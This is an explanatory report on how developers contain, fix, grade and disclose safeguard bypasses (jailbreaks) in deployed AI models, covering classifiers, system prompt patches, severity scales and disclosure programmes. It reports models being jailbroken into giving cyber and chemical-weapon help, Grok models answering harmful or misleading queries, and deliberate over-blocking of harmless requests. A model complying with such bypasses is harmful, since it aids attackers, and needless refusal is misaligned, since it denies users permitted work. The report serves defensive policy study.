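# Remediation After a Safeguard Bypass Is Found in a Deployed AI Model

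## Safeguards on a deployed model and what a bypass of them is

A deployed AI model is one that a developer has released for other people to use, through a chat product or an API, which lets outside software send it requests. The model can usually do things that its developer doesn't want it to do for strangers. For instance, the skills it uses to repair software can also be used to break into it. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving prohibited help. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Remediation means containing a confirmed bypass, fixing it, verifying the fix and informing the people it affects.

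Developers have put most of their safeguard work into two areas, biological weapons and offensive hacking, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safeguards by the non-profit FAR.AI. Much of the public evidence about fixing bypasses concerns the same two areas.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted model, one that runs on servers under the developer's control, for a working attack on a widely used program. Before the user's request, the model receives the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. The system prompt is plain text, so the developer can change it without training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a policy, kept in the system prompt, on when a model operating a computer must ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI says it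 keeps the policy there partly so that it can update it rapidly if it finds a problem.

The request also goes through a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges text and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a design in which an input classifier reads the request and a separate output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. The developer trains both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

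If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which has had refusal training. The developer trained it on examples of declining such requests and rewarded it for declining them. What the model learned is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to compute every answer.

More checks run while the model is writing its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. When the classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream to the user, and a separate check decides whether to resume or block it. OpenAI also scans every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts the flagged responses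 using a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones.

A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content that is apparent only when the answer is read with the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports replacing separate classifiers for requests and responses with an exchange classifier, which judges both together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful attempts by more than half. When any of these classifiers blocks a request, the user may see a refusal, or the system may send the request to a less capable model as a fallback.

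The remaining layers apply to accounts. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban the account. Vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for more permissive settings and, if approved, may be able to make requests that the system blocks for the public.

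### Which layers a developer can change, and for whom

Refusal training is the only layer on that path that is stored in the weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts safeguards in a way that shows this division. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse both alter the model. Detection systems and access controls operate outside the model, and a developer can tighten, loosen or replace them without changing the weights.

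Two cases do not fit this distinction neatly. Activation classifiers leave the weights unchanged, but they read internal activations that differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a set for each model. A developer can also train a model to have more than one refusal boundary. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a second, stricter boundary, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI can therefore change what the model refuses without a new training run, but only by switching between boundaries it has already trained.

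The outer layers can vary even when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The form for general use has additional safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

All this assumes that the developer runs the model. It can then change a safeguard for every user at once, without anyone installing anything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced such a change about two months after Fable 5's release. The change was meant to reduce false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. A developer can use the same central control to tighten a safeguard after a bypass.

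A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer has no system prompt to edit, no classifier in the path and no account to suspend. Whoever runs the copy may add their own safeguards or none. Refusal training remains in the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that harmful fine-tuning can undo it, sometimes with only dozens of examples. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one.

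This matters more as open-weight models improve. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in May that a US government evaluation had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The newsletter said that people who handle vulnerability reports must now account for "uncontrolled fine-tunes". Most of the remedies available to a developer after a bypass require a hosted model.

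### What counts as a bypass

A confirmed bypass of a deployed model has to get past all the safeguards active in production. A prompt can defeat one layer and still be stopped by another. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The low figure is less alarming than it looks because OpenAI built the set from attacks aimed at its earlier models, and the deployed product has further safeguards in addition to the model's refusals.

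The seriousness of a bypass also depends on what the model outputs. Many requests are dual use. For example, a defender and an attacker may both want a list of the flaws in a program. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Someone who gets one of these requests past the classifier has bypassed it but may have obtained nothing dangerous, and Anthropic classes such cases as minor. After a hacker posted outputs from Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance.

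A strict definition like this suits a developer, which would rather not announce that someone has bypassed its model's safeguards, but some independent critics have argued along similar lines. On his blog, Simon Willison took up the argument that one alleged bypass of Fable 5 consisted of ordinary defensive requests, and that no one could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

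Bypasses also differ in breadth. A narrow bypass works only for one or a few requests or behaviours. A universal bypass is a single technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, without the attacker having to redesign it for each. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The bypass drew prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied.

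Universal bypasses worry developers most because serious harm usually takes many steps, and a universal bypass could help with all of them, while a narrow one might help with only one. OpenAI's working assumption for biological weapons is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it is less concerned about a single harmful answer that gets past one layer of safeguards.

Two reports of a "universal jailbreak" may describe rather different findings, because sources measure breadth differently. Timm and colleagues call a technique universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the five domains they test, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, so a technique that works only for cyberattacks can qualify. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks treats breadth as a matter of degree and gives no points to a technique that works on only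 one vulnerability.

### Why a fix is not a software patch

Software companies have a settled routine for fixing flaws. Someone reports a bug, the vendor confirms it, and the flaw gets an entry and a severity ranking under CVE, a public scheme. An engineer then rewrites the faulty lines and ships an update. The trade association techUK (2025) warns that businesses wrongly expect the same process to work for AI systems, which, unlike traditional software, do not consist of static lines of code.

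Developers write rules about what a model may help with, but the model and its classifiers learn the boundary between allowed and blocked requests from examples, so a bypass usually cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. Developers can find where the boundary lies only by testing prompts. A common way to close a bypass is to train on more examples, which shifts the boundary around them by an amount nobody can predict. Similar prompts still work if the boundary moves too little, and false positives increase if it moves too far. The Frontier Model Forum warns that continual patching can make a model refuse legitimate medical questions.

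According to the same report, refusal training has a further weakness in that it changes the model's surface behaviour but does not remove the underlying capability. The knowledge is still in the weights, and a different phrasing may elicit it. The same prompt can fail to bypass the safeguard on one attempt and succeed on the next, so developers and testers report success rates.

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, liken the result to the cat-and-mouse game of cybersecurity, with developers applying "bandaids" to a specific attack mechanism while many similar ones may remain. Timm and colleagues built their test on a similar assumption. They expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to do poorly, because providers patch widely circulated attacks, so they kept the underlying mechanism and wrote new prompts. Quanta Magazine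 explains that companies can seem to patch a jailbreak very quickly because they can filter out forbidden prompts before the model receives them, without retraining it. Filters have the same limitation, since they block only the prompts they detect.

People in the field disagree about how much better a developer can do. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by saying that fixing them takes long-term effort across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject this argument in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about different bypasses. Anthropic's draft scale allows for bypasses that have no near-term mitigation because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model, which the developer could not remove without damaging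 the product.

OpenAI considers it likely that some universal bypasses exist for any model built on deep learning, and Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible. Test results so far are consistent with these views. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass.

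### Four things that "fixed" can mean

When a developer announces that it has fixed a bypass, the claim may be any of these:

- The reported prompt no longer works.
- Variants of the prompt no longer work, including rewordings and the same approach applied to other requests.
- The whole class of technique no longer works, however an attacker carries it out.
- The harm is no longer reachable through this model by any known route.

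A developer can check whether the reported prompt still works by replaying it, and can repeat the test as the system changes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such retesting, meant to ensure that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods remain covered. Checking variants takes more work because someone has to produce them. No complete list of cases exists for a whole class of technique, so the only possible evidence of a fix is that capable people tried to revive the technique and failed.

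OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced different results depending on how testers looked for jailbreaks. Replaying historical jailbreaks turned up no material regressions, and systematic variations on established attacks produced no successful exploits on the company's benchmark. But when testers searched for new techniques, they found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI had to add further mitigations. Someone who ran only the first two tests would have thought the model could not be made to give this help.

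A harm can also become unreachable in one domain while staying reachable in others. Timm and colleagues ran the same expert-assembled attacks on two successive versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Ten of the attacks were universal for biological weapons against the older version, and none were against the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer version did no better or did worse. The biology result holds only for the attacks in the toolkit, which left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so the word "known" in the last of the four aims is an important qualification.

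The aims also do not form a strict hierarchy. In biology tests of GPT-5.5, experts could still get past the model's refusal training, but the surrounding safeguards blocked the serious cases that the testers had identified and verified, so those routes did not lead to harm.

Developers often don't make clear in public statements which aim they have met. The block rate of over 99% that Anthropic gave for its repair of Fable 5 refers to the specific technique in one report. After the UK institute's six-hour bypass of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates to its safeguards, but a configuration issue in the version it supplied kept the institute from verifying the final setup. Outsiders therefore had no independent confirmation of even the narrowest claim, that the reported attack had stopped working.

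## Confirming a reported bypass and grading its severity

A developer may learn of a bypass from its own red team, a customer, another company, a government institute or a hobbyist who has already posted it online. Staff then have to work out whether the bypass succeeds against the live product, which other products it affects, what an attacker gains from it and whether anyone has already used it. They use these findings to decide how urgently to respond.

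### How reports arrive

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to an August 2026 essay on disclosure by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws that let a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings that the company grades against a rubric they can't see. Some bounties are meant to catch bypasses before they reach production. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced one for universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly.

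Anthropic's NDA terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's cover all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Researchers therefore can't publish after a fix unless the company agrees. It is also unclear whether they may warn a second developer whose model is vulnerable to the same technique.

Some secrecy is justified because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but argue that software security already had a less restrictive approach. Under its older norms, a researcher kept quiet for a few months while the vendor worked on a fix, could still tell other affected parties in private, and then published. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organisation what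 is wrong with it. NDAs may already be deterring some capable people. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News mostly criticised it, and one wrote that the work matched their interests but that the NDA was a lot to ask.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has very different terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the channel after the US government intervened over a reported bypass of Fable 5. The timing fits that explanation but does not rule out others.

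Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across disciplines, and relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track what happens next. The user can also report a legal issue through a form, with a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are for complaints about a particular response, and neither has a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of requests.

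SpaceXAI directs reports about model behaviour to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's record of a danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. OpenAI also testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI, although it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report for that reason. An understaffed inbox would explain the SpaceXAI case just as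 well.

Having contacts at a developer helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and he reports that they listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Independent researchers also worry that probing a model for harmful output breaks the developer's usage policy, and legal protections for good-faith security research may not cover jailbreaks. Some researchers post their findings on X instead, where the developer and potential attackers see them at the same time.

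### Reproducing the bypass and finding how far it reaches

A useful report contains enough detail for someone else to repeat the result. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty pays nothing for reports that lack this detail. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, gave the company only verbal evidence of a bypass. Staff then examined a report that they believed had prompted the order.

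The developer has to repeat the attack on the production configuration, with the same system prompt, classifiers and account permissions that the reporter had. Otherwise it may confirm a bypass that the live system would stop, or miss one that depends on a particular setting. A screenshot of a model agreeing to a bad request is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker who posted Fable 5's outputs had only gotten past the model's conversational refusals, and that the separate classifiers were still in force.

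Blocked requests to Fable 5 fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so staff need to check which model wrote the reported answer. They also need to run the prompt many times to measure its success rate. The rate matters for grading severity because a technique that works on the first or second try is more useful to an attacker than one that takes hours of retries.

The next step is to check where else the technique works. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own chat and coding products, its API, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. Selected organisations can also use Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted form of the same model. A technique that defeats refusal training could therefore work on both models, while one that evades a classifier matters only where that classifier is running.

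The same technique may work on other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its member firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since done so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members share, which would let outsiders judge whether a warning to one developer usually reaches the others.

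### Comparing the output with what is already available

A real bypass may still give an attacker nothing new. To check, the developer gives the same task to weaker public models, without any bypass, and compares the answers. Anthropic did this with the report that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

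This comparison is strong evidence about the outputs in the report, but it gives less evidence about what the same technique might produce on a harder target. Testers can learn that only by trying the technique on tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, although the severity of the bypass was in dispute at the time.

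Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 already depend on a comparison of this kind. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system.
- **High-risk dual use** covers tasks that security professionals do every day but that look the same as an attack, such as developing exploits. Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.
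- **Low-risk dual use** leans towards defence, and includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, managing patches and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the same flaws, and as low-risk if they can. To decide which category a reported bypass reached, staff therefore have to consider both the output and what other models can currently do.

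### Searching past traffic

Other people may have been using a bypass for weeks before anyone reports it, and the developer needs records of past conversations to find out. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. In its June statement, it said this policy change "carries real costs for us with customers" but lets it research and mitigate jailbreaks. A customer who sends a model confidential code or documents has reason to prefer that nobody stores them.

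The retention period limits how far back a search can go. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the government acted, so all its traffic was still within the 30-day retention period. If the report had come in the fourth month, most of the model's traffic would no longer have been searchable. Anthropic did not describe any search of past traffic for the reported technique in its June posts, so it is not publicly known whether anyone else had used it.

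Searching stored conversations for the exact prompt in a report would miss anyone who had reworded it. A developer that has trained a classifier to catch the technique can run the classifier on both stored and new conversations. It will also flag harmless conversations, so someone has to read enough of the flagged conversations to tell a defender's work from an attack.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

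Software companies grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the dispute over Fable 5 began. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had been working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos models in cyber defence.

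The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit frameworks or weaker models offer the same help | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
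| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many targets or attack types |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
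| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if its output helps experts as well as novices. A technique that only a very skilled prompter can carry out, but that produces expert-level exploits, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain because the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the answers that work.

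The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

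The provisional level is a floor. Graders may raise it if they think that the calculation understates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for raising it:

- One particular output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely deployed software.
- No near-term mitigation exists.
- The jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings to create a materially worse risk.

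This discretion is needed because the scores are added together. A technique that works only once, takes great effort, and is known to a single trusted researcher will score low on three of the four axes. If its one result is a previously unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of machines, a low grade would be badly wrong. The floor also stops a developer from arguing for a lower grade after a high total, but it doesn't affect how leniently the developer scored the four axes.

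Anthropic has specified a response only for the most severe class of jailbreak on the scale, for which it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. It is also creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. The posts that introduced the scale set no deadlines for the lower levels, where most reports will presumably fall.

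### How the same behaviour can drop to zero

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component that let attackers run their own code on affected machines. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. The grader would then have scored the other three axes, and the jailbreak would have received a serious grade.

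If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the attacker gains nothing, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and the technique might be just as broad and easy to use, but the rating differs because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A grade is therefore valid only for the date it was assigned. Graders can recalculate it when the baseline moves without violating the floor rule, which limits what they can do with a given calculation. AI models are improving so fast that a baseline could move within months.

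The rule makes sense for deciding which bypass to fix first, but it also means that if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar bypasses of everyone else's models are graded as less severe, even though attackers now have more help than before. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) addresses this problem, arguing that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. FAR.AI's benchmark estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. Anthropic's draft leaves open whether a rival's model belongs in the baseline if an attacker would have to jailbreak that one too. This didn't matter in the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic found that other models gave the same help without a bypass.

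### Other ways of grading

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, designed a scale for the US government to use. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes four axes:

- **Universality** is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in a single domain, or across several domains.
- **Depth** is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.
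- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the resulting content is, compared with what people could already obtain.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Three of these overlap with Anthropic's axes, but depth has no direct counterpart. Depth matters because a jailbreak that lasts through hours of autonomous work can carry an attack through many steps, while one that fails after a single answer leaves the attacker to do the rest. Anthropic designed its scale only for cyber jailbreaks, whereas CNAS's universality criterion also extends across domains, so a technique that unlocks both hacking and biological weapons would rank above one that unlocks only hacking.

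CNAS pairs its axes with four increasingly strong responses: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. Governments can also protect the likely targets, for instance by helping to secure the systems that a newly unlocked attack threatens. CNAS says that higher risk warrants a stronger and faster response, but it does not specify which scores call for which response, which leaves room for the disputes the scale is supposed to settle.

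In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among the system's criteria. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, as one would expect given that Anthropic belongs to the Forum, along with Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores jailbreaks by their effectiveness across models, topics and scenarios. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* reports that the organisation uses the score to sort the hundreds of submissions it receives each month. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* puts "blast radius", the impact across different models, among its main dimensions. This matters to 0DIN because it buys jailbreaks for many companies' models, whereas a single developer mostly needs to know about its own.

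People who have worked with CVSS warn against relying too heavily on any such severity score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's newsletter article, cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and moved to a decision framework. A major complaint was that CVSS measures theoretical severity but not whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

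Anthropic's four axes have the same gap. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are actively using, yet none of the axes measures active use. A grader would have to use the discretion to raise the level to reflect it, so searching past traffic matters more than the scoring rubric suggests. Resilient Cyber also points out that the axes don't account for what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot. The developer may not know which of these its customers have built, so customers would have to do some of the grading themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

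### Who should do the grading

For now, developers mostly grade reports about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Rubrics also differ, so a finding can rank as critical at one company and minor at another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale and want developers to publish similar rubrics for other dangers, in enough detail for an outside expert to check a grade. Under their proposal, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and published statistics would include the override.

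Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about who owns the scale. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to own it, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Still, any scale that developers control will invite doubts when they use it to call their own bypasses minor.

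Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house. It would accept reports all year, grade them against a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem, after which the researcher could publish and collect a bounty that the developers jointly funded. The clearing house would also publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the fixes took, which outsiders currently have no systematic way to learn.

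Outside researchers can report a jailbreak that its developer won't accept through FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities. The tool sends reports about AI flaws into the process used by the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. The center takes in reports, coordinates fixes among the affected vendors and publishes advisories, and no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

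Combining so many functions in one body has risks. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that conflating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response may produce mechanisms that are too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The Forum represents the companies that a clearing house would scrutinise, but the distinction matters in practice. A developer working on a fix needs the full prompt within hours, while a regulator or the public can use a summary months later, and circulating the prompt widely would help attackers. Software vendors accept the CERT process partly because the center can publish without them. The center could also publish a jailbreak without the developer, but only the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards, so FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond.

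## Measures available within hours: system prompt changes, simple filters and account blocks

Retraining a model or a classifier takes time, and a confirmed bypass keeps working in the meantime. A developer that hosts its model can usually make some changes the same day, such as editing the system prompt, blocking known strings, lowering a classifier's threshold, limiting how much each user sends, or suspending accounts. None of these requires training, and most work best as containment while staff prepare a more lasting fix.

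### Adding an instruction to the system prompt

An edited system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly once the developer deploys it to its servers, Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025). The edit takes minutes, so review and testing account for most of the delay. At Anthropic, the owner of the system prompt for Claude Code, a coding product, must approve any change to it, two members of the product's team told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

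Anthropic's published system prompts for its chat apps show what protective instructions look like. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt bans reproducing lyrics, even when a user pastes them in line by line and describes them as their own song. Once the model declines, it must also decline narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. It must rely on its own knowledge of a work's age, whatever the user says. These clauses address familiar ways around a ban, although Willison suspects that Anthropic added the section because of a lawsuit by music publishers.

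The model may not follow an instruction added to the system prompt, because it computes its answer from the system prompt and the conversation together, as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this is a learned tendency that no separate program enforces. An attacker can write a long message that contradicts the instruction, reinterprets it or makes it seem irrelevant.

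The same competition can also hurt legitimate users. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that "do not do this" instructions influence Claude very strongly, and that it gets confused if a user later asks for something that conflicts with them. His colleague Cat Wu described finding instructions that were right only about 90% of the time, even though the model received them every time. A ban written in a hurry after a bypass is likely to have the same problem.

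A prompt change also reaches only the products that use that prompt. Companies that build on the API normally write their own prompts, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's published prompt updates do not apply to its API. An attacker with API access can therefore avoid an instruction that Anthropic adds only to its chat app. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) from xAI, now SpaceXAI, describes a fixed safety prompt that comes before every conversation, with any system message from the customer appended to it. An instruction added there also reaches API users, but a badly worded one affects every customer's product.

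Outsiders can see few of these changes. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that xAI regularly released its full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems. Anthropic's published record is incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, its output included rules that were absent from the published prompt and attributed them to another layer of instructions. Anthropic has also changed the published prompts of Opus 4 and Haiku 4.5 without changing their version numbers, so a bypass that fails one month may have worked on the same version the month before.

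### How much protective prompts reduce attacks

In tests, protective prompts have provided anything from near-total protection to none. The largest improvement comes from *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?*, a test by the security company SplxAI, in which Grok 4 scored 0.42% on the company's safety rubric without a system prompt and 98.81% with a basic one. SplxAI sells prompt hardening, so it benefits from reporting a large improvement. Grok 4 also started from an unusually low score, compared with 18.04% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o without a system prompt in SplxAI's test.

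xAI reported strong results of its own. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company tested thousands of harmful queries across six languages, with a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt. Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of the queries, even when testers added jailbreak text. xAI attributes this to the model reasoning about the policy before it answers. However, it gave no answer rate without the prompt, so nobody outside can calculate the improvement.

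There are also reasons to doubt the 1% figure. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that about a week after the card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent. Its author suggests that xAI's test queries may have been unrealistic, perhaps because they stated the harmful intent openly. The model also complied with harmful requests more often in agentic work. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks, xAI measured a 14% answer rate without any jailbreak. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a 30% violation rate on the same benchmark, compared with 2% or less for jailbreaks in chat.

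xAI's explanation about reasoning does get some support from a different test. The company added a line telling Grok 4 Fast to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. Dishonest responses fell from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned before answering, but only from 63% to 54% when it didn't, according to xAI. A developer that relies on a prompt to protect a fast, non-reasoning version of its model should probably expect less from it.

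*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studied requests in which the harm becomes apparent only when the model combines pieces of information from a long text. The researchers changed only the system prompt, adding a request to consider the potential harm of the combined information, and all three models they tested became safer. The share of safe responses from GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 68% to 97%, and from 40% to 95% in the worst test condition. The researchers also tested the models on 100 sensitive but harmless queries at three context lengths, and found that the prompt's effect on needless refusals differed from model to model.

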